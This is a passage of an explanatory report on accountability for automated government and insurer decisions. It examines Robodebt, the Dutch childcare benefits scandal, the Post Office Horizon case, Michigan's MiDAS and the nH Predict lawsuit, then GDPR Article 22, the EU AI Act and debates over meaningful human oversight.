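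The agency would still owe her something, because its decision, made under powers it alone holds, denied her money she was entitled to. It should pay her that money, compensate her for the trouble, tell her what happened, and find out whether it has happened to others. These duties come from the agency's role and her entitlement, so they do not depend on a finding of fault. Courts reason this way when they quash a conviction after new evidence appears, even if the police, the jury and the judge all acted reasonably.

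The responsibility gap has much less force for institutions, because Matthias's premises concern when it is just to blame a person, and Bovens's stages do not require anyone to be blameworthy. A minister can explain a scheme, answer questions about it and lose her post over it without having foreseen a particular error. Even if Matthias is right about every learning machine, his argument does not exempt an agency from accountability. The real obstacles to accountability are those in the stopped-payment case, such as missing records, a secret formula and a forum with no authority over the vendor, and officials and legislators can do something about all of them.

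Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for harms that many people help cause. Under strict liability, the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it whether or not anyone proves fault. Victims then don't bear the cost of bad luck, and vendors and agencies have a reason to be careful even where no court could trace a mistake. But strict liability could make an agency slow to adopt a system that would help more people than it harmed, unless the agency already pays for its human staff's errors.

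Money may not be enough for the people harmed. *Why do people sue doctors?* (Vincent, Young and Phillips, 1994) reports a survey of 227 patients and relatives who had chosen to sue over medical injuries, often grave ones. Besides compensation, their reasons included wanting an explanation, wanting to prevent the same thing from happening to others, and believing that staff or the organisation should have to account for what they had done. These people may not resemble benefit claimants. Still, an agency can meet most of those wishes without identifying a culprit.

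People who have suffered a serious wrong often want to see someone punished, but if a machine did the damage, there may be nobody who deserves it. Danaher called this the retribution gap in a 2016 article. He feared that people would then lose confidence in the law or turn on a scapegoat. The caseworker is the obvious scapegoat because her name is on the letter. An institution would be right to refuse to make her one, even though this may leave some claimants dissatisfied.

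The opposite danger is that prompt payment without a finding of fault will end the search for people who are to blame. Nobody was at fault in the imagined case, but in an ordinary one someone may have ignored the warning about four-weekly pay, and a claimant who has her money back has little reason to keep asking who did. A scheme that pays first therefore needs a separate inquiry into how the error happened, with the power to continue after the last claimant has settled.

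## What happened when institutions relied on automated systems that were wrong?

Public bodies in Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and Michigan have wrongly accused thousands of people of owing or stealing money, relying at least partly on computer output. Inquiries and courts have since established much of what went wrong. An American insurer faces a related accusation in a lawsuit over its software. The insurer denies it, and no court has yet ruled on it.

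### Robodebt

Australia pays working-age benefits by the fortnight and reduces them according to what the recipient earned in that fortnight, but the tax office records annual pay. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the fortnightly earnings with the tax records. Where they didn't match, the software spread a person's pay evenly over the period in the tax record, often a full year, and treated any resulting overpayment as a debt.

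Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. She declares her income correctly. Dividing her annual pay of $26,000 by 26 assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's rules. In a simplified version, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and each further dollar she earns reduces it by 50 cents.

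| Her 13 fortnights on benefits | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit due in total | $7,800 | $1,950 |

She received $7,800 and was entitled to all of it. The averaged figures make it look as if she was entitled to $1,950, so she gets a bill for the other $5,850.

Another woman with the same annual pay might have earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight all year and hidden it once she started claiming benefits. She really would owe $5,850. Because the two women's annual totals are identical, only payslips or bank records for the fortnights in question could show which of them owes money.

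Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records started an investigation. A compliance officer looked at the file and could ask the employer for payroll records. Under the new scheme, the department skipped that step in most cases and instead wrote to the recipient, asking her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from a job she had left years before, the department relied on her averaged income. It had been sending about 20,000 such letters a year, and was soon sending that many a week.

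The law required the government to show that a person owed it money, and an average did not show that, but in practice the letters left recipients to prove that they didn't owe it. SBS's *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt*, a Russian-language report by the Australian broadcaster, describes the case of Nicole Hibberd-Smith, who had gone on benefits after her husband died unexpectedly. A letter told her that she owed $3,000, should check her income details, and faced legal action if she didn't pay. She tried a legal centre, found a long waiting list, gave up and borrowed the money.

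Several people who could have stopped the scheme knew of the flaw early. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that raising debts from averages was probably unlawful. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department running the scheme neither appealed nor changed its method. Successful claimants had their debts cancelled, but the letters continued. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that it could not base a debt on averaging alone.

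Australia's illegal Robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. Together with A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts and an earlier settlement of A$112 million, this brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the scheme was supposed to recover.

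Officials have had to answer for Robodebt in detail, but the consequences have been limited. A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times (SBS, *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*). Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department that ran the scheme, committed 12 of the breaches, which included failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice.

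The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. According to ACOSS (2026), the national body for community welfare groups, the anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison.

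The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it lacked the admissible evidence to prove an offence. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that such commissions can compel witnesses to answer, but in exchange prosecutors may not use those answers against them. In Bovens's terms, the public gained information and debate partly by giving up one possible consequence.

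### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a predictive model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff who opened a high-scoring file received no information about why it had scored high.

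The model helped choose whom to check, but the authority's later decisions caused most of the harm. If a parent could not document a small part of her childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to return all of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Teams of human investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because their childminding agency was under suspicion.

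Officials and judges therefore failed to check that each individual was treated justly. They had the file in front of them but did not ask whether the demand was proportionate to the mistake. Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser inside the tax authority and now the government minister in charge of redress, warned in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly in one of the group cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

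The national ombudsman criticised the same group case in 2017, and a lawyer for the parents, two journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking about it. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office.

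It is hard to say how many parents the authority wronged. About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government recognised over 43,000 as victims and promised each at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government announcement. But the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that at least 20,000 parents were recognised in error. If these sources are right, the number of real victims among those recognised may be nearer 23,000. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays NRC's finding and adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about the problem, which delayed help for the real victims. The government is not asking parents who were recognised in error to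 repay the money.

By February 2026 every recognised parent had received an assessment, but about 7,400 were contesting theirs. Parents who lost a home or a job can claim additional compensation. About 19,000 had done so by March and 3,300 had been paid, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). About 9,000 parents were waiting for a commission that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to switch to faster routes with standard amounts. In September Palmen warned that even those routes were too slow to meet her end-of-2027 target. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation was settling about 300 claims a month but needed to settle 675.

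A court in The Hague widened the state's liability on 25 November 2026. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) summarises the ruling as holding the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Members of parliament asked the government about it a week later. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly, and seized part of the mother's wages. The court held that the state should have foreseen the damage to the whole family and had taken too little account of the children. It treated the case as exceptional, so other children will have to prove that the state was careless towards them too.

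### Horizon

Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, did not make decisions about anyone. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, there was a shortfall.

Suppose a fault causes the Post Office's accounting system to record one £8,000 delivery of cash twice. The accounts now show £16,000 in the safe, but the branch manager counts £8,000. The Post Office would ask her to pay the difference. Its contract made branch managers, known as subpostmasters, liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated them as liable for shortfalls in general. Some paid from their savings. Others knowingly signed accounts that did not match the cash because they needed to open the next morning, and the Post Office then prosecuted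 them for false accounting.

An investigator could have asked whether the missing money had ever existed. The Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, had little interest in that question. When managers complained, it told them that the Horizon system was robust. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* summarises the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the original Horizon system could make errors. About 1,000 people were convicted, and he considered it a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

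The law made it easier for the Post Office to rely on its computer records. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule because it seemed a pointless burden for routine records. Courts now apply an older presumption about machines and assume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If there is such evidence, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it was reliable.

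Subpostmasters had difficulty finding evidence that Horizon was wrong, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults. A subpostmaster could deny taking the money, but this proved little, since a guilty person would also deny it. Civil cases were no easier. In 2007 the High Court held that Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, had to show that accounts he had signed were wrong. He could not, and a dispute over a shortfall of about £25,000 left him with a bill of about £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs.

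The presumption also confuses how reliable a system usually is with whether it caused a particular shortfall. A system can be right nearly all the time and still be the most likely cause. If 10,000 branches each settle their accounts monthly, and the software gets one account in 10,000 badly wrong, it produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If four managers a year steal similar amounts, the software causes three in four of the large unexplained shortfalls, even though it is 99.99 per cent reliable. The court needs to compare how often the software makes such errors with how often managers steal, but the presumption gives it no reason to do so.

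In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the legal presumption that computers work correctly. Any new rule must let prosecutors use routine evidence such as text messages without calling an engineer each time, but it must also cover evidence from faulty systems like the Post Office's Horizon.

The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. A group of 555 then took the Post Office to the High Court, which ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Most of the convictions still stood when a television drama made them a national scandal in January 2024. Parliament then quashed convictions by statute, without waiting for individual appeals. By early 2026 the Ministry of Justice had identified 611 covered by the Act, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation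 from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

More than 14,000 claimants had been paid a total of about £1,731 million by 30 September 2026, and 87 per cent of the claims received had been settled, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The scheme for people with quashed convictions closes to new claims in July 2027. The government has ordered an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

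Claimants describe the compensation process as a second ordeal. John Hyde, a legal journalist, calls it slow and adversarial in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026), and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers. Some claimants still face a version of the old problem because, where records are missing, there must be evidence that a Horizon shortfall was more likely than not. The Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* says that this test may sometimes require less evidence than usual.

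Assigning blame has taken longer than paying compensation. The inquiry's first volume covered the harm and the compensation, and left responsibility for later. Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute, but The Justice Gap reported early in 2026 that the company had paid nothing towards a bill of about £2 billion. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that the department was still reviewing those cases in July 2026.

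### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' reports and could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case.

One of its methods resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants received benefits by the week. The software could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have worked while claiming. The system then sent a questionnaire and recorded fraud if no reply came within ten days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended.

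Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two sets of records is not evidence of intent. An official would have had to decide whether the claimant had lied, the claimant had made a mistake or the employer had misreported the claimant's information, but MiDAS skipped that decision. The consequences were harsher than in Australia, because the penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, with interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

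The state later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. It found that 85 per cent of the roughly 40,000 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the roughly 22,600 in which an official had played some part. The two groups contained different cases, so the gap does not measure exactly what the officials contributed. But the figures suggest that their involvement helped, though it left the findings far from reliable.

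Lawyers for unemployed workers noticed the pattern, and a federal lawsuit in 2015 put pressure on the agency to stop. In 2017 the agency settled that case and agreed to the review. Institutions have answered for MiDAS mostly by paying out public money. Refunds came to about $21 million. Victims also wanted damages for harms the accusations had caused, including bankruptcies and ruined credit. The state argued that they could not sue it for these damages, but lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022. It then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, ending the main class action about eight years after it began.

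### nH Predict

The private case concerns older Americans who need to recover in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Many have Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides their public health cover. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays with a tool called nH Predict. The tool uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a stay will last.

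InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a 2023 report by the news site STAT, which cited internal documents, that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that leaves a margin of less than five hours. If the report is accurate, staff were expected to treat a prediction as an instruction. Even if the tool estimated the average stay well, patients who heal slowly would lose their cover because most people like them heal faster.

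Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the tool in place of doctors to cut off care. They also allege that patients win over 90 per cent of appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Even if both figures are right, the error rate for all denials is probably lower than 90 per cent, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, the success rate suggests that some patients who never appealed would have won.

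The companies deny the central claim. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's care and discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve cover. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, and only these doctors can refuse it. The companies say the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

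The companies' account still gives the tool some influence. They say coordinators use it to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient should stay, although the coordinator's clinical judgment determines the schedule. A doctor can refuse cover only in a case that someone has sent to her. If a target pushed coordinators to send cases once the projected days ran out, the tool could shorten stays even if no doctor saw its estimate. Niu's distinction between the right to decide and control over what reaches the person who decides applies here.

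In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue over whether the insurer broke its written statement that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge required the companies to hand over records of how they evaluated and paid the coordinators who make recommendations, and documents on the tool's purpose and oversight. The companies can withhold the source code and the underlying data. The order also cites a Senate report's finding that the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the patients' account, but it doesn't show that the tool caused it, because a new contractor with new staff and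 procedures arrived at the same time.

In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, that patients cannot challenge prices filed with a regulator. This matters because the patients argue, among other things, that they overpaid for insurance that did not include the review they were promised, as the plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) explains. They must ask for class status by 31 December 2026, and Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Even if the patients win, they will have established only that the insurer broke its contract. Medicare law prevents this lawsuit from deciding whether any particular patient should have stayed longer.

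### Was it the software or the policy?

One way to separate the two is to imagine clerks carrying out the same policy with paper files.

| Case | Kind of system | Would clerks with the same policy have done the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed formula | Yes, but far more slowly |
| Dutch benefits | Predictive model for choosing files | Largely, because people applied the all-or-nothing rule |
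| Horizon | Accounting software with faults | No, because many of the shortfalls would not have existed |
| MiDAS | Mostly fixed rules | Partly, though a clerk would have had to decide that someone had lied |
| nH Predict | Predictive model | Disputed |

The Post Office's Horizon system is the clearest case of software failure. Its bugs caused the false shortfalls, but they do not explain the prosecutions. A bank that finds an error in its accounts normally looks for the cause before it calls the police. The Post Office had reasons not to look, because questioning one shortfall would have cast doubt on earlier convictions and on a very expensive system.

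Robodebt's formula worked as its designers intended. Paul Daly, a scholar of administrative law, wrote in 2019 that the scheme was a "straightforward example" of officials neglecting the norms of administrative justice. Daly's *Artificial Administration in Action* contrasts it with a Wisconsin court that let judges consult the COMPAS risk score but required them to give independent reasons for a sentence. On this reading the software hardly mattered, because averaging income was unlawful whether a computer or a clerk did it.

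Automation changed which cases were worth pursuing. Australian officials had sometimes used income averages before 2015, but the practice did limited damage while somebody had to work on each file. When each investigation takes hours, an agency has to choose its targets, and it will usually prefer people against whom it has good evidence. Once an accusation takes almost no work to send, weak ones are worth sending too, because some of the recipients will pay. The agency passes the work of investigating to the accused. This is also why the burden of proof shifted to the accused in both Australia and Michigan, although nobody in either place announced a change in the law of evidence.

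Automation also removes officials who might resist a bad policy, but the Dutch case shows the risk of relying on such officials. People made most of the decisions there, and the policy continued for two years after one of them objected in writing.

The opacity of machine learning explains little of this. Robodebt's calculation was a simple division by 26, and MiDAS's wage-spreading is no harder to follow. Horizon was opaque to subpostmasters because other people held the records. Among the public cases, the Dutch model is the strongest candidate for a failure caused by opacity, since officials could not see why it had selected a family. But court judgments stated the rule that bankrupted the family. Officials who want to prevent a repetition would gain more from a legal opinion they are willing to act on than from a more interpretable model.

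Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability all appear in these cases, and the people nearest the machine often took the blame, as Elish would predict. Subpostmasters went to prison while the supplier kept its contracts. A less familiar pattern is that in every public case, lawyers, tribunal members, claimants or the institution's own staff had told somebody with authority about the problem well before the institution stopped. The information stayed with people who could correct one file or write one memo but could not halt the system.

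### The cases nobody exposed

These scandals are a biased sample. Each is known only because someone exposed it, so they cannot show how often automated systems fail.

The sample probably leans towards failures that victims could discover and challenge. Someone charged with a false debt gets a letter, so she at least knows that something has happened, but a person whom software wrongly leaves out of a benefit may never learn that she qualified. Lawyers are also more likely to take cases that involve large sums. Victims who can compare their cases, as the British exam students and the 555 subpostmasters did, have a better chance of exposing the error.

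The same bias weakens the argument about opacity. Simple rules may dominate the known scandals partly because outsiders can prove that a simple rule is wrong. A claimant could refute Robodebt's calculation with 13 payslips. Someone who suspects that a predictive model has treated her unfairly needs the data, an expert and a court willing to order disclosure. Three years into the nH Predict case, the patients have won access to the training manuals and the staff incentives but not to the code. The known cases show that a disaster of this kind can happen without machine learning, but they are much weaker evidence of how many disasters machine learning has already caused.

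## Does a human in the loop keep a decision accountable?

Many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when an official had helped make them. Lawmakers still treat human review as a main safeguard against bad automated decisions. Whether it keeps a decision accountable depends on what the law requires the reviewer to do and whether her employer lets her do it.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

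Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

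Read literally, the word "solely" in Article 22 lets an agency avoid these requirements by having an official sign off each case, which gives it a reason to employ reviewers who change nothing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes two attempts by regulators to prevent this. European data protection authorities said human oversight must be more than "just a token gesture", and the UK's regulator said Article 22 still applies to a decision that someone has merely "rubber-stamped".

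### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

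If the court had accepted this argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but denied deciding anything, while the lender that makes the decision generally doesn't know how the score works. The court therefore treated the score as the decision. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score played a "determining role". Software alone had calculated the score, so the decision was "solely" automated whatever the bank's staff did afterwards. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't object.

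The court's reasoning may apply well beyond credit scoring. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*.

If caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office confirm nearly every flag, the part-time worker could argue that the score stopped her payment. The office might reply that SCHUFA involved two organisations, whereas here one agency runs the software and makes the decision, so she knows whom to ask. That answers the court's worry about a gap between organisations, but a score can determine the outcome just as easily when one office does both. Parliament could also authorise the software by statute, if the statute included safeguards such as a right to human intervention.

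The wording of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed revising it in its Digital Omnibus package. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the revision. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position. The European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Once it does, the institutions must negotiate a final text.

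### Oversight by design, later than planned

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

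The legal scholar Melanie Fink analyses Article 14 in a chapter summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026). She judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. She also cautions against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. A software company can do much to help a caseworker understand the system, for example by displaying the reasons for a flag. It can also add an "overrule" button, but only the benefits office can give the caseworker enough time to decide whether to press it.

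The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Digital Policy Alert records that the Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June 2026 and that it took effect on 27 July. Until the duties begin, a claimant has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

### Britain and California

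The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations use software alone to make most significant decisions about people, which Article 22 prohibits by default. The organisation must inform the person and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone approve the software's output without considering it should not be enough to avoid these rules.

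Britain has therefore raised the standard for human reviewers but made human review optional in many cases until somebody complains. The part-time worker would learn of her right to a human review after her rent was due. Green objects that such rights place the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use them.

California's 2026 law on firing is narrower, because it concerns decisions that AI makes alone. "Alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely". If software produces a list of employees to fire and a manager approves it in a minute, someone has to decide whether the AI made the decision alone.

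### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green examined 41 texts on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents, and sorted them by the role each gives the human.

| Approach | Number | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 | Nominal human involvement is enough to avoid the rule |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive, under which a person must make the final decision if the impact is high | People often overrule the software in the wrong cases |
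| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" precisely |

Green's first finding is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. The bail studies described earlier suggest the same. He also cites research on London police, who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations are a popular remedy, but in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. He thinks the job is close to impossible, since an agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

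Green also finds that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court let judges consult the COMPAS score and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out the contradiction in allowing a score on the condition that it changes no sentences, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm's precision, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

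Green's numbers do not show how common each approach is worldwide, because he searched for documents that mention human oversight, and ten of the 41 concern two disputed kinds of American risk tool. His first finding is too strong if it means that people always fail. He acknowledges that staff at the child protection hotline overrode many of the software's errors, and the later meta-analyses found that people usually decide better with AI than without it. But few of the policies he surveyed require agencies to show that their reviewers catch errors.

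Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues more radically that people should bind themselves in advance to following AI advice, because they mistake hard cases for easy ones and so ignore the advice when it would help them most. This is sensible for a narrow prediction task in which the AI has proved more accurate and has all the relevant information. But it would have failed the widow, whose reason for sending her form late was in a letter that the scoring system could not process.

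### Justify the system first

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which puts the burden on the agency before it uses a high-stakes system. He doesn't want the software to run without human reviewers.

The agency must first write a justification. Some uses are ruled out however accurate the software is, and Green would include facial recognition by police. For other uses, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software may do most of the work if the algorithm has passed rigorous tests and the decision needs little discretion. People should decide without the algorithm if it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In mixed cases, people should remain in charge, and the agency may add software only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

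An agency that wants a person and software to work together has to test them together. Green suggests testing the arrangement with members of the public in a laboratory, then with practitioners, and monitoring it after launch. One design worth testing requires the reviewer to record her own view before she sees the software's recommendation.

The agency then publishes its justification and cannot use the system until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the existing procedure in which they publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them.

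The benefits office would have to disclose that about three in four of the people it flags owe nothing, and how many of those people its caseworkers correctly cleared in a trial. A legislature might accept those figures for software that opens an inquiry but reject them for software that stops a payment. If it approved the scheme anyway and a scandal followed, scrutiny would start with the people who had defended the cut-off of 80.

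However, the agency would write the report itself and has a strong incentive to make the software look good. Companies and campaign groups are more likely than claimants to comment on the report. Officials could also deflect blame by pointing to the council's approval, much as they now point to the caseworker. Approval at least leaves a record of what the agency claimed, which people can compare with what happened.

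### Control without a person at the button

"Meaningful human control" became a popular phrase in the debate about autonomous weapons, and Green notes that its imprecision left people without any agreement about what it requires. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a definition in 2018. They set two conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
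2. **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's conduct to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and that others may justly hold her responsible for its effects.

The benefits software fails the tracking condition in the part-time worker's case. The office's reason for stopping a payment is that it has paid someone too much, but the software responds to a jump in monthly income. If that jump comes from two pay days in one month, the software still flags the payment, even though the office hasn't overpaid the worker. The caseworker doesn't satisfy the tracing condition because she doesn't know how the formula works. The head of the agency might satisfy it if he had read the test results and accepted that he would have to answer for them.

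On this definition, control can exist without anyone in the loop. A well-maintained speed camera responds to the relevant fact, a car's speed, and a named official can understand the camera and answer for it. An agency can also put a person in the loop and still lack control. But someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant. If the minister bought the software to save money, it may respond to that reason even when it wrongly stops payments.

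The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every target. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where to send a weapon and for how long, and the word "appropriate" means the amount of judgment can vary with the circumstances. The directive also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. This review resembles the first half of Green's proposal but does not include the public vote.

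The directive is easier to satisfy than the philosophers' definition in one respect. A commander could think carefully before launching a weapon that then fails to distinguish a surrendering soldier from an attacking one. She would have exercised judgment over the use of force, but the weapon would not be tracking a reason that should have stopped it.

### Someone who answers

Most of Green's evidence concerns accuracy and bias. A defender of oversight can accept it and still argue that the caseworker matters because a claimant can talk to her. She can hear the explanation about pay days, give reasons for her decision, and withdraw it if those reasons were bad. A tribunal can also question her. Engin and colleagues made the related argument that a chain of authority ending in software leads to no one.

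An office that keeps a human reviewer so that everyone has a person to question may make less accurate decisions, because a reviewer can add more errors than she removes. Some claimants might still prefer this, but nobody should hide any extra errors from them.

The office may also be able to answer for its decisions without having a person review every file. It could name an official who has to explain the system's decisions, hear complaints and correct mistakes, while the software handles routine cases. In Himmelreich's comparison, Odysseus could not steer while he was tied up, but he was still answerable for the order to tie him. The argument from answerability therefore requires someone in the office with knowledge and power, but only sometimes a person reviewing each decision. Where a decision calls for discretion, as the widow's did, the official who answers for it should be the one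 who read the letter.

A caseworker who lacks that knowledge and power gives the office someone to blame. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief called the investigative work "sloppy", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

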